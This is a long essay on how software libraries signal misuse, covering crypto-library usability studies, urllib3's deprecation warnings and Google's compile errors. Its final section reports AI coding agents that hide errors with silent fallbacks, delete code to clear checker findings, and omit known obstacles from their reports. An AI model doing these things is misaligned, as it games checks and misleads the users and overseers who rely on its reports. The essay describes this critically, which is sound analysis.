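- A library should be hard to misuse, and incorrect use should lead to visible errors.
- Developers should have a testing mode, in which they can reduce or turn off security for convenience.

PyCrypto's ECB default breaks the rules on defaults and visible errors. PyCryptodome requires the cipher mode as an argument, so omitting it causes a visible error, but a developer can still choose ECB for a long message. The testing mode is in effect an opt-out, with the usual risk that somebody will leave it on in the finished product.

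Another principle is that a library should be easy to use even without documentation. H-BRS adds that developers will make dangerous mistakes if a library gives the false impression of being self-explanatory. `AES.new(key)` gives this impression because it looks complete.

These principles came from experience and earlier advice, not experiments. According to *Don't forget your classics* (2021), they build on Joshua Bloch's general guidance on library design from 2006, and research on usable security libraries draws on 45 years of such work.

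Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019), in *Usability Smells*, compared the principles with the problems developers reported. They collected 2,491 questions about seven cryptographic libraries from the programming site Stack Overflow, found 2,317 of them relevant and sorted these into 16 kinds of problem, such as missing documentation and requests for example code. This method is good for finding confusing libraries but is likely to miss unsafe defaults, because a developer whose ECB program works has no reason to ask a question.

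### Five Python libraries compared

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, ran the first controlled comparison of cryptographic libraries. They sent 52,448 emails to people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, without mentioning security or offering payment. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, 256 finished, used their assigned library and returned valid answers.

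Each participant got one of five libraries. The designers of cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl had aimed to make encryption simple, mostly by giving developers fewer decisions to make. The designers of PyCrypto and M2Crypto claimed no such aim. Participants wrote their code in a browser for an imaginary app whose users collect evidence of pollution and child labour in dangerous places. They therefore knew that security mattered, and developers working to an ordinary deadline may well do worse.

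Some participants worked on symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. They had to create a key and store it in a password-protected file, and to encrypt and decrypt a text. Others had three tasks in asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt.

Two researchers independently checked every solution, and a third settled their disagreements. A solution counted as working if it ran without errors, passed the tests and completed the task. The researchers scored only working solutions for security, and a solution failed if it contained even one unsafe choice.

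The table gives the results for the symmetric tasks, with PyCrypto as the baseline. An asterisk marks a difference from PyCrypto that could easily be due to chance. The usability score is the participants' own rating out of 100. Ordinary consumer products average 68 on this scale.

| Library | Odds of working code | Odds that working code is secure | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
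| M2Crypto | 0.26 | 2.2* | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | 1.7* | 19.3 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | 0.10 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| PyNaCl | 1.6* | 11.3 | 67.2 |

All three simplified libraries did far better than PyCrypto on security, but the table compares odds (successes divided by failures), and a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. About 15% of the working PyCrypto solutions were secure, against about 70% for cryptography.io, so the odds were 0.18 and 2.33. The second is 13 times the first, although 70% is less than five times 15%. (The 19.3 in the table comes from a statistical model that also allows for each person doing several tasks.) Acar and colleagues describe Keyczar as "almost 25×" as likely to produce a secure solution, which can't be literally true, since 25 times 15% is 375%.

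Most attempts to use Keyczar failed, which its security figure doesn't show. Only 16 of 40 symmetric attempts and 7 of 51 asymmetric attempts worked, and 18 of those 23 solutions were secure. Its documentation was an 11-page report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant spelled out in large letters, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Outside the study, a developer who gives up on Keyczar may turn to PyCrypto and get no benefit from Keyczar's security.

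A fairer measure is the share of all attempts that produced code that was both working and secure. For the symmetric tasks, that share was about 13% with PyCrypto, 30% with Keyczar and 63% with cryptography.io.

### Unsafe defaults, forced choices and no choice

The mistakes in the encryption task come close to testing the options that a library designer has for an ambiguous call:

| Library | Who chooses the mode and IV | Participants | Weak algorithm | Weak mode | Fixed or empty IV |
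|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | The developer, or else an unsafe default | 41 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| M2Crypto | The developer, with no default | 20 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| cryptography.io | The library | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one M2Crypto solution used a weak mode, compared with 23 PyCrypto solutions. M2Crypto made developers name a mode, while PyCrypto participants either left it out and got the weak default or chose ECB themselves. This suggests that forcing a choice is better than supplying a bad default, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Fewer M2Crypto solutions worked, so fewer were scored. The top search results for M2Crypto also happened to show good code, while those for PyCrypto used DES, an old and weak algorithm.

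Requiring a choice helped less with the IV. Nine M2Crypto participants supplied a fixed or empty value, presumably because the library required an IV and the program ran with any value. A developer who sees an error about a missing argument learns that the argument exists, but not that it has to be random. cryptography.io avoids this problem by handling the IV itself.

The simple interface protected participants only in the tasks it covered. cryptography.io has a high-level layer, called "recipes", and a low-level one, called "hazmat" (short for hazardous materials). Participants could encrypt a text with a recipe, and all the working solutions were secure. Storing a key under a password required the low-level layer, and only about 30% of those solutions were secure. This is better evidence that simplicity improves security than the comparison between libraries, because the developers and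 documentation were the same for both tasks. However, key storage may simply be the harder task.

PyNaCl had no function for turning a password into a key. Of the 29 participants given symmetric encryption tasks with PyNaCl, 17 wrote their own insecure version, often by applying a simple hash function, which lets an attacker try passwords quickly. Omitting a risky feature from a library may lead developers to do something riskier, just as a strict file loader can lead them to turn the check off.

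### Documentation and copied examples

Good documentation helped people write working programs. Participants rated PyCrypto, which has a complicated interface but reasonable documentation, well above Keyczar, which has a simple interface but poor documentation. The odds of working code were also about three times higher when a participant pasted code during the task. Python experience made no clear difference.

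None of this applied to security. Pasting code did not predict secure solutions, and PyCrypto's better documentation did not make up for its unsafe choices. Some of the documentation made the problem worse, because its examples used AES in ECB mode. Of the 11 PyCrypto participants who chose DES for the key file, nine cited blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code.

Acar and several of the same colleagues had already studied this problem in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016). Their main result, as the University of Maryland summarises it, was that developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on security tasks than those who used the official Android documentation. In the 2017 experiment, participants often left the official pages because they couldn't find what they needed. A library's maintainers can't correct every old answer on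 the web, but they can publish an example good enough that developers don't need to look elsewhere.

An example may not prevent mistakes if the documentation doesn't explain it. When a program turns a password into a key, it should mix in a *salt*, a random value that stops attackers from preparing their guesses in advance. The cryptography.io documentation had an example with a random salt but didn't say why it was random. Ten participants used a fixed salt, possibly because they thought the randomness was just a detail of the example.

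The experiment can't fully separate the effects of documentation from those of design, because each library came with its own documentation. A study could separate them by giving two groups the same library with different manuals. Acar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes their finding that documentation helps with function but not security plausible but not proven.

After the tasks, participants reviewed their code and said whether they thought it was secure. In 78 of 396 cases (19.7%), they said it was secure although the researchers had found a flaw. This false confidence was not clearly less common with any one library or among participants with a security background. Developers' doubts about their own code are therefore not a reliable safeguard, and a confident developer has little reason to read the documentation.

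The hardest task was checking a certificate, the signed file a website uses to prove its identity. Only 22.4% of the participants given the asymmetric cryptography tasks got this working, and none of their solutions was secure. A program that skips part of the check still accepts every genuine website, so it seems to work until somebody presents a false certificate.

### A partial replication in 2024

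Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Write, Read, or Fix?*, repeated part of the experiment with freelancers and students, whom they paid $35 each. They used the symmetric tasks and the old versions of PyCrypto and cryptography.io. Thirty-five participants wrote code from scratch:

| Result | PyCrypto | cryptography.io |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 34 |
| Working and secure | 13 | 14 |
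| Working but insecure | 17 | 6 |
| Not working | 6 | 14 |

Among working solutions, 70% were secure with cryptography.io and 43% with PyCrypto. The original study found a larger gap in the same direction. But the share of all attempts that produced a secure solution was almost the same for both libraries. Most of the other attempts with cryptography.io didn't work, while most of those with PyCrypto worked but were insecure.

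The developers may not have noticed these failures. Most of the functional bugs, across both libraries, were in programs that ran and passed the tests but didn't complete the task, for example because they didn't store the key in the right folder. The security percentages cover only working solutions, so a library can look secure in such a study partly because its less capable users don't produce a working solution. The group was small, so the difference in working code could be due to chance.

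Fulton and colleagues also gave finished programs with planted faults to 77 other participants. Forty of them had to fix the code and could run it. All 40 ran it first, and 31 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. The 40 found 24 of 200 security flaws. The other 37, who could only read the code, found 75 of 185. Being able to run the program apparently made people worse at finding its security flaws, because they took a successful run to mean they were done. All participants could earn a $5 bonus for finding most of the functional bugs, which probably drew attention away from security, though employers also tend to reward working code.

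### A version of PyCrypto that warns

If developers stop at the first successful run, a warning has to appear during that run. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) patched PyCrypto to show such warnings. The patch intercepts calls that create a weak object, such as an ECB cipher or an outdated hash function. It finds the line of the developer's program that made the call, prints a message and lets the program continue.

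The long message starts with a flashing red warning sign and names the problem, such as the use of the weak algorithm RC4. Below that, it shows the file, line number and line of code, and explains the risk. It then gives a secure replacement to copy, instructions for turning the warning off and links to further reading.

Fifty-three developers took part, with an average of almost 16 years of experience. They worked on two tasks much like the earlier symmetric ones, some with the patched library and some with the ordinary one. The researchers then compared solutions that triggered the warning with solutions in the control group that would have triggered it:

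| | Secure in the end | Still insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer saw the warning | 8 | 3 |
| Control group, no warning | 1 | 21 |

The warning led to a secure solution in 8 of 11 cases (73%), compared with 1 of 22 (4.5%) without it. Secure solutions were therefore 16 times as common with the warning, though the paper reports 15, probably because of rounding. The odds of a secure solution were 8/3 with the warning and 1/21 without it, a ratio of 56. Both ratios describe the same 33 solutions, and the second is larger only because odds grow quickly as a success rate approaches 100%.

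The ratio and the odds ratio also depend heavily on the single control solution that ended up secure. If there had been two, the ratio would have fallen from 16 to 8 and the odds ratio from 56 to 27. The gap would have narrowed only from 68 to 64 percentage points, so it is the most useful number to remember.

In a simple test on the table, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (*p* < 0.01). But that test treats the 33 solutions as independent, and each participant had two tasks, so some people may appear twice. A more elaborate model was inconclusive, with an odds ratio anywhere between 0.04 and 492. Five more people saw a warning and then dropped out. Even if all five had left their code insecure, at least half of the warnings would have worked, which is still far more than 1 in 22. The warning almost certainly helped, but 73% is only a rough estimate of how often it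 works.

Only three of the eight repairs used the suggested code unchanged. In the other five, developers switched to AES but chose another secure mode, in two cases apparently because they couldn't get the suggestion to run. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from learning that there was a problem.

Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the patched library and 26.9% with the ordinary one. The improvement was limited because the warning covered only 24 of the 44 solutions that were insecure at the end. For example, the patch recommended CTR mode but didn't check whether the IV was random, so a developer could follow the advice, reuse an IV and get no further message.

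Warnings that miss some insecure code could mislead people who take the lack of a warning as approval. In the key storage task, 73% of participants with the patched library judged the security of their own code correctly, compared with 100% of the control group. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning judged correctly, compared with 66% of the control group. These groups are too small to settle the matter, but the worry is reasonable. One of Hugging Face's scanners caused the same confusion when it reported "No issue" for a file format it couldn't check.

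Gorski and colleagues also compared their patched library with the libraries in the 2017 study and ranked it among the better ones. This comparison is weak because the results depend so much on who takes part that only comparisons within a single experiment are very informative. Participants using unpatched PyCrypto wrote secure code about 15% of the time in the 2017 study, 27% in this one and 43% in the 2024 replication.

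### What a warning should contain

A warning only works if developers read it. Barik and colleagues (2017) used eye tracking to study how people deal with error messages from a Java compiler. *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the participants in that study read the messages but found them about as hard to read as source code. That is a good argument for short messages, since a developer who has just got a program running won't want to work through a long one.

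The 2020 study itself asked 25 professional developers in Cologne to design a better warning. They met in four groups for about two and a half hours, listed what they would find helpful, drew their own versions and then criticised the one from the 2018 experiment. Five elements turned up in most of the drawings:

- a label that says whether the message is a warning or an error
- a short title that names the problem
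- the file and line of code
- a link to more detail
- colour, with red kept for errors

For `AES.new(key)`, such a message might read "Warning: ECB mode reveals repeated text (report.py, line 12)", followed by a link. The developers found the 2018 version much too long for a console, where it is mixed with other output. One, whose project produced a couple of thousand warnings, didn't want a full page for each. But they liked the same text for a code editor, where a developer can open the details on request.

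The participants disagreed most about remedies. Only six drawings suggested a safer alternative, and most of the groups didn't want example code in the console. Some argued that a library can't know why a developer chose an old algorithm, that examples go out of date, and that people would paste them without thinking. These objections are untested preferences, whereas researchers had tested the long warning with example code and found that it worked. Since most of the repairs weren't copied from the example, a short warning with a link might work nearly as well, but it would be worth comparing the two before removing the example code.

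The developers wanted to be able to turn warnings off, because some programs must use an old algorithm to read old data, but several thought the instructions for doing so belonged in the documentation. One pointed out that people would copy the line that silences the message, which is the opposite of what whoever wrote the warning wanted. The error messages in tiktoken and PyTorch have this weakness, since both give the unsafe remedy first. Moving that remedy to a linked page would delay a developer who needs it by perhaps a minute.

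One participant suggested removing the insecure option in stages, so that the next version of a library could still decrypt old data with a weak algorithm but no longer encrypt new data with it. This would keep old files readable, but another participant noted that it wouldn't help somebody whose program has to send data to an old system.

The sample was small and local, and all 25 participants were men, so the five elements are only a sensible starting point. Nineteen said they would add such warnings to a library of their own. Of the five who wouldn't, three preferred to phase out the insecure function and two to put the advice in the documentation.

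### Warnings compared with exceptions

Several developers in the Cologne groups admitted that they would ignore a warning at first and concentrate on getting the program to work, but no group proposed an error instead. One participant argued that an error means the program has stopped working correctly, whereas a weak algorithm works and "it's just not secure". The mistake is dangerous because the program still works, but developers who classify messages this way may be annoyed enough by an error to switch to another library.

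The 2018 experiment can't show who is right, because no group's program stopped with an exception. An exception would presumably have influenced the three developers who left their code insecure after a warning, including one who tried to suppress the message. It might also have led some people to use the quickest setting that removed it, as many users of `torch.load` did. The M2Crypto results support both guesses, since developers who had to choose mostly picked a good mode but often made up a bad IV.

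A reliable comparison of warnings and exceptions would need many more participants. Suppose a warning leads to a repair 73% of the time and an exception 90% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 triggered messages in each group. In the 2018 experiment, researchers emailed 38,533 invitations, and the participants who finished triggered 11 messages. Fulton and colleagues report that researchers can no longer recruit through GitHub this way.

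The volunteers also differ from the developers a library has to reach. They were unpaid, worked on two or three short tasks and saw a new kind of message once or twice. Gorski and colleagues planned a field study of how people respond to seeing such warnings repeatedly, because their experiment couldn't test this. In ordinary work, a developer may have seen the same message hundreds of times, or may never see it because the program runs on a server. The 73% is therefore probably close to the best a warning can achieve, since it comes from attentive readers who saw the message right after the mistake.

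## Three years of deprecation warnings in urllib3

In the PyCrypto experiment, 8 of 11 cases with a visible warning ended in secure code. The Python library urllib3, which sends requests to web servers, issued deprecation warnings in ordinary use for three years. It is one of the three most downloaded Python packages, and many other libraries call it on their users' behalf.

A server's reply includes *headers*, short fields that give details such as the content's type and length. In urllib3, the method `getheaders()` returned all of them and `getheader(name)` returned one. The maintainers wanted developers to use the `headers` attribute instead. The old calls weren't ambiguous, but the maintainers still had to choose between letting them work silently, warning and raising an error.

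### A removal that lasted three days

Seth Larson, a urllib3 maintainer, writes in *Deprecations via warnings don't work for Python libraries* that the maintainers had known since 2019 that some of the library's functions were problematic. A test version of urllib3 2.0 changed how the two methods behaved. According to urllib3's release notes, the maintainers then restored the old behaviour and instead *deprecated* the methods, announcing that they would remove them later.

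Accounts differ on when the warnings began. Larson dates the deprecation to 2022, while Willison (2025), in a post that borrows Larson's title, dates it to version 2.0.0 in April 2023. urllib3's changelog supports Larson, because the maintainers had already deprecated the methods in an update to the older 1.26 series:

| Version | Date | The two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26.13 | 23 November 2022 | Deprecated |
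| 2.0.0 | 26 April 2023 | Deprecated, with removal promised for 2.1.0 |
| 2.1.0 | 13 November 2023 | Still present |
| 2.6.0 | 5 December 2025 | Removed |
| 2.6.1 | 8 December 2025 | Restored |

The notice period was therefore three years and twelve days. urllib3 gave notice in its documentation, in its changelog and through a `DeprecationWarning` each time a program called one of the methods. Its *v2.0 Migration Guide* also asked maintainers of other packages to run their tests with all warnings visible and to take the warnings "seriously", since they would become errors after version 2.1.0.

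Version 2.1.0 came out with both methods still in place. By version 2.5.0, in June 2025, the guide listed 2.6.0 as the new deadline. A developer who had read the first deadline and then found that everything still worked had some reason to discount the second. Even the maintainers took seven weeks after deprecating `getheaders()` to remove some leftover calls to it from urllib3's own code.

When urllib3's maintainers removed the methods, code broke in several projects, including the Python clients for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and Fastly, a web delivery company. The client for OpenStack's storage system also needed a repair, which Roussel made in *Fix compatibility with urllib3 v2.6* with a tiny change, replacing `getheader` with `headers.get`.

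Staying on an older version was a poor solution because 2.6.0 also fixed two security flaws, both rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity. One let a server send a small amount of compressed data that expanded until it used up the computer's memory. For three days, users of the affected libraries had to choose between a known vulnerability and a program that might crash. The maintainers could have avoided this by releasing the security fixes first and removing the methods in a later version.

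### A warning inside another library

The Kubernetes client called `getheaders()` in code that ran only when a request failed. franck-ada's pull request to the client includes an example from a user, efussi, who was using the automation tool Ansible to delete some settings that didn't exist. With the old urllib3, this should have happened:

1. The server replied that it couldn't find the settings.
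2. The client prepared an exception to report this and called `getheaders()` to include the reply's headers.
3. urllib3 issued a `DeprecationWarning` about the line in the client that made the call.
4. Python hid the warning, and the user saw the exception about the missing settings.

With 2.6.0, the second step failed. efussi got a message that an `HTTPResponse` object had no attribute `getheaders`, which didn't indicate that the settings were missing. The client's developers could easily have missed the warning in their tests too, because it appeared only if a test made a real request fail.

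Python decides whether to show a warning by checking an ordered list of filters. Each filter has an action, such as "show" or "ignore", and a description of the warnings it covers. Python applies the first filter that matches. By default, the first filter shows a `DeprecationWarning` if it comes from `__main__`, the file that the user runs directly, and the second ignores every other `DeprecationWarning`. The faulty line was in the client rather than the user's file, so the second filter hid the warning.

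Library developers can choose a more visible category. The table is based on Python's documentation and shows what happens if nobody has changed the filters:

| Category | Intended readers | From the file the user runs | From an imported library |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DeprecationWarning` | Other Python developers | Shown | Hidden |
| `FutureWarning` | Users of the finished application | Shown | Shown |
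| `UserWarning` | Anyone; used if the library names no category | Shown | Shown |

PyTorch used a `FutureWarning` before it changed the default in `torch.load`, so the message was visible even when another library made the call. None of these categories guarantees that anyone sees the message, because Python's documentation gives application developers a short piece of code that hides every warning from their users.

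Python also hides repeats of a visible warning with the same text, category, file and line number, so a developer can miss the only copy among the program's other startup output.

Python tracks repeated warnings separately in each process. Large training jobs usually run at least one process per GPU, so a job on 384 GPUs, like BLOOM's, could print the same "once only" warning 384 times. Changing the warning filters in one process doesn't necessarily change them in the others. The `PYTHONWARNINGS` environment variable is more reliable because processes inherit it when they start.

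### Why Python hides deprecation warnings

Python used to show deprecation warnings to everyone. *PEP 565* (Coghlan, 2017), a proposal for changing the language, explains why versions 2.7 and 3.2 stopped doing so. Someone who used a code-checking tool written in Python might see a warning on every run about a line inside the tool. All they could usefully do was report it to the tool's developers. The warning was almost entirely useless to people who didn't know their application was written in Python.

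Hiding the warnings also kept them from developers who needed them. Python's built-in testing tool, `unittest`, turned them back on. Nobody explicitly asked the developers of other testing tools to do the same, and many of those tools left the warnings hidden. People who wrote short scripts without tests never saw them. Python 3.7 therefore adopted Coghlan's compromise, which shows the warnings only for code in the file the user runs.

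Contributors had argued about this on a Python mailing list just before the proposal. Moore (2017) worried about users who can't fix an application or easily upgrade it. Ethan Furman replied that seeing a warning is a much smaller problem than having a program "suddenly stop working because nobody noticed something was being deprecated". Moore admitted overstating the point and remembered many complaints from when the warnings were visible, but couldn't find hard facts to confirm this. Both worries were reasonable, and what Furman described later happened to urllib3's users.

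The compromise can't help much when one library calls another, which is where urllib3's warnings mattered most. Coghlan acknowledged that code in supporting modules with few automated tests would remain a problem. He advised people to run affected applications with the warnings turned on and read the output, which works for developers who already suspect that something is wrong.

### Readers who could not fix the code

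Somebody did tell the Kubernetes project about the deprecation, so visibility doesn't explain everything. Issue 2280 in its tracker is titled "getheaders is deprecated in urllib3 >= 2.0.0". Issue numbers run in order, so it must have been filed between issue 2260, *kubernetes 3.1.0 is failing with python 3.12* (2024), from August 2024, and issue 2424, *Vulnerability [CVE-2025-50182, CVE-2025-50181] is getting reported for package urllib3* (2025), from 24 July 2025. That was at least four months before the removal, but the client still called `getheaders()` in December.

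The maintainers couldn't just correct the line, because a program called OpenAPI Generator had written that part of the client from a description of Kubernetes' web API. A maintainer explained in December that any correction would disappear the next time the project ran the generator. In a bug report to the generator's developers, potiuk, who worked on a client for the workflow program Airflow, traced that client's use of the method to the generator too.

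A Kubernetes user who saw the warning therefore had to report it to the client's maintainers, who had to report it to the generator's developers. Each could reasonably have thought that somebody else should act. The generator's developers could best fix the code for everyone, but they might never run the error-handling code in the clients their program generates.

As a workaround, the Kubernetes client's maintainers could store the correction as a separate patch and apply it each time they regenerated the files. Debian's *rest_urllib_headers.diff* is a one-line patch of this kind for version 35.0.0 of the client. Finucane (2026) proposed a broader set of patches in *Remove use of deprecated urllib3 functionality*, but withdrew them in January because upgrading the generator seemed better than adding more patches. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / kubernetes-client/python issues and pull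 requests*, a proposal for that upgrade was still open around March.

Three days of errors had prompted several developers to write patches, but urllib3 2.6.1 restored the old methods, which removed the urgency to finish the work. franck-ada opened a pull request on the day the methods returned. It received no final decision, and a bot labelled it "rotten" in May 2026.

### Larson's conclusion

Larson concluded that `DeprecationWarning` "in its current state does not work for deprecating APIs", at least for Python libraries. (An API is the set of functions a library offers to other programs.) Larson regretted this because the warnings are easy to use, built into the language and don't bother people who have nothing to change.

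The same post describes two alternatives. Each library could define its own category of warning that Python doesn't hide. Or libraries could stop giving advance notice and release major versions more often, so that developers expect changes when the first part of the version number goes up.

The first idea depends on which category the custom warning is based on. A Python warning filter also applies to categories derived from the one it names, so a custom category based on `DeprecationWarning` is hidden in the same places. *PEP 565* nevertheless recommended basing custom warnings on `DeprecationWarning` in Python 3.7 and later. This gives developers a separate name to use in their filters, but the message stays hidden when the deprecated call is inside another library, unless the category is based on `UserWarning` or `FutureWarning` instead.

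urllib3's maintainers have since combined the two ideas. Version 2.7.0, released in May 2026, uses `FutureWarning` for existing deprecation notices "for better visibility", according to its release notes on NewReleases, and postpones the removals to version 3.0. More people will see the warnings, but many of them will be users of other people's libraries, the group that Python wanted to spare when it hid deprecation warnings.

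Waiting for version 3.0 may help more. The migration guide had recommended that other packages accept any urllib3 version from 1.26 up to, but not including, 3. Projects that followed this advice accepted 2.6.0 automatically and could break without changing anything. The same limit will exclude version 3.0 until their maintainers allow it.

### Google's compile errors and code reviews

Google largely removed compiler warnings from its C++ and Java builds because developers ignored them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company presents problems found by *static analysis*, which examines code without running it.

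Google's early attempts to use FindBugs, a Java tool, failed. In 2006 a team put its nightly results on a web page, but few engineers visited the page because it wasn't part of their usual work. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough for anyone to act on.

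The team behind Google's C++ compiler had more success with a different method:

1. It wrote a check and ran it over all of Google's code.
2. It refined the check and used software to correct every existing case.
3. It then turned the check on as an error, so that new code with the fault wouldn't compile.

The team chose errors because it had found that developers ignored compiler warnings. In an example from an LLVM Project Blog (2011) post about Google's practice, a programmer assigned `false` to a pointer, a variable that holds the location of a value, but probably meant to change the value itself. Google's compiler stopped with an error and showed the exact line.

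A check can become a compile error at Google only if it is easy to understand, concerns correctness rather than style, offers a clear fix and produces no "effective false positives". Sadowski and colleagues count a message as an effective false positive if the developer takes no useful action, so by this standard even a correct warning is a failure of the tool if nobody understands it.

One check, for example, correctly flagged calls to a text-formatting function that had the wrong number of arguments. About once a week, a developer reported that the check had miscounted. It had skipped the developer's placeholders because the function doesn't support them. The reports stopped after the team added a note to the message saying that only `%s` works.

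Less certain findings appear during code review, when another engineer reads a change before it enters the shared code. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the team disables a check if its "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks. Developers are more willing to consider these findings during review than when they are trying to get a program to run. The developers in the PyCrypto warning study might have welcomed this timing, since several said they would concentrate on getting a program to work first.

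The evidence for errors over warnings is good but not conclusive. Sadowski and colleagues report what worked at one company and give no figure for how many compiler warnings developers ignored. Their surveys suggest that timing matters. Developers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use, presumably because testing and review had removed most of the serious problems in that code. *The Unexplored Terrain of Compiler Warnings* (2022) describes research on the benefits of fixing compiler warnings as minimal and most of the data as coming from informal sources.

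urllib3's maintainers couldn't copy the whole method. Google keeps nearly all its code in one place, any engineer can propose a change to any of it, and a team can correct every caller before turning on an error. urllib3's maintainers can't make the Kubernetes project accept a correction. They could still have tested a version without the methods against well-known packages that depend on urllib3, including requests that fail, and they would probably have found the Kubernetes problem before the release.

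Python also has a partial substitute for Google's early checks. Developers can mark a function with `@deprecated`, and type checkers, which look for mismatched types without running the code, will then report each use. This can find calls in error-handling code that tests never reach. However, the generated code that potiuk quoted doesn't declare a type for the reply, so a type checker probably couldn't have told that the reply's `getheaders()` method belonged to urllib3.

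### The defence of warnings

Larson's conclusion may be too broad, because people noticed only the projects that broke. A developer who saw the warning in 2023 and replaced `getheaders()` had no reason to report a problem in 2025. Nobody has counted the projects that did this, so the incident shows that warnings didn't work for some important libraries, but not that they generally fail.

Warnings are also little burden to developers if their tests are set up to catch them. Willison quotes James Bennett, who encourages employers to run tests with `-Wonce::DeprecationWarning`, which shows each message once per process. A stricter option is to turn deprecation warnings into errors in the tests, so that developers have to deal with each new one before the tests pass. Users of the finished program see nothing. This is close to Google's approach, but each project has to set it up itself.

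In *Mitigating python deprecation message frustrations*, a discussion on Python's forum, one contributor called the present system "pretty decent" because developers can control it precisely. Someone had suggested that Python warn people when they install a package. The contributor replied that the installer can't detect which functions a program will use, so it would have to list every deprecation in every package, and that few people read its output anyway.

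An error reaches more people, but not all of them can fix the code. The Ansible user in the Kubernetes case could only edit the installed files by hand, go back to an older urllib3 or wait. It is therefore reasonable to show a `DeprecationWarning` first, for developers who test with warnings on, then a `FutureWarning` for at least one release, and to remove the function only in a new major version. The `FutureWarning` will annoy some users who can't fix the code, but they can report it while their programs still work.

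This order leaves some projects on the old major version for a long time, and they will need security fixes. urllib3's maintainers provided these fixes for the 1.26 series for more than a year after releasing version 2.0. Doing so again may be harder because the project's funding has declined sharply, according to the notes for version 2.7.0.

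## AI coding agents that meet errors and missing data

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the output and edits the program again. Unlike many of the people who saw urllib3's warnings, it can usually fix the code. When a library raises an error, the agent typically gets the full message within seconds and can change the faulty line at once. Errors should therefore be more useful to agents than to people, but an agent can also change the line in a way that removes the error without fixing the fault.

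### A missing column that becomes a zero

In January 2026, the executive Jamie Twiss described in IEEE Spectrum a small test of how AI models respond to missing data. The models were given a program that failed because it referred to a data column that didn't exist. A model could either report the missing column or invent a substitute that made the program run. The test was informal and developers have since replaced the models, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about current agents.

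Suppose a lender has a file of applicants with the columns `debt` and `annual_income`. A program asks pandas, a Python library for tables, for a column called `income`, and pandas raises a `KeyError`. An agent told to get the program running might write this:

```python
try:
    income = applicants["income"]
except KeyError:
    income = 0
applicants["can_repay"] = income > applicants["debt"]
```

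The error now disappears in four steps:

1. pandas looks for `income`, doesn't find it and raises a `KeyError`.
2. The new code catches the exception and sets `income` to 0.
3. The last line compares 0 with each applicant's debt, so `can_repay` is `False` for everyone.
4. The program finishes normally and produces a complete table without any message.

The original call was clearly an error because the column doesn't exist, but the right repair is ambiguous. The developer may have meant `annual_income`, or may have wanted a monthly figure that nobody collected. The pandas error left that decision to the caller, and the generated code then used a guess without reporting it.

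The Python tutorial's advice to catch only expected exceptions doesn't help, because this handler names exactly the right type. The fault is the zero.

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a system that writes small programs to play a game. One program, for collecting flint, was supposed to mine gravel with an approved function. If that function was missing, the program used a lower-level digging command, which bypassed the system's usual way of reporting failures. The system's feedback was to "fail loudly rather than naive fallback", and the revised program let the error through. So a model can remove a bad fallback when the feedback identifies it.

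It is unclear how often generated code hides exceptions like this. *CatchAll* (2026), which uses language models to write exception handlers for Java and Android programs, found that try-catch blocks account for more than 85% of the explicit exception handling in 3,200 Android projects. That figure does not measure how many of those blocks conceal a fault.

Agents can also remove a problem by deleting the code that contains it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted rule violations in proposed code changes and gave three coding agents the findings of a commercial checker. The checker normally treats a deletion as a problem too. When the researchers turned that part off, the number of runs in which the agent removed the defect by deletion rose sharply:

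| Agent's model | Deletions with the check on (of 125 runs) | Deletions with it off (of 125 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 7 | 19 |
| Sonnet | 2 | 29 |
| Fable | 0 | 17 |

A simple count of remaining violations would score every one of these deletions as a repair.

### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent can hide an error without changing the exception handling, by finishing the parts of the task that work and leaving the rest out of its report to the user.

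OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which documents the company's safety tests, covers the subject in a section called "Blocker Deception".

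According to the card's overview, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Since the agent had already come across the obstacle in these cases, a more noticeable error from the library might not have changed the report.

An agent also has to choose between guessing and asking, much as a library chooses between a default and an error. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. It also says that in Codex the model can continue with other work while it waits, and that if the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions except about consequential decisions. Under this policy, the agent in the lending example should check the file's column names,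 find `annual_income` and ask whether that is the right figure. The policy is a good one, although a library can't follow it because it has nobody to ask. It also requires the agent to find out that something is missing.

### Partial data and explicit refusals

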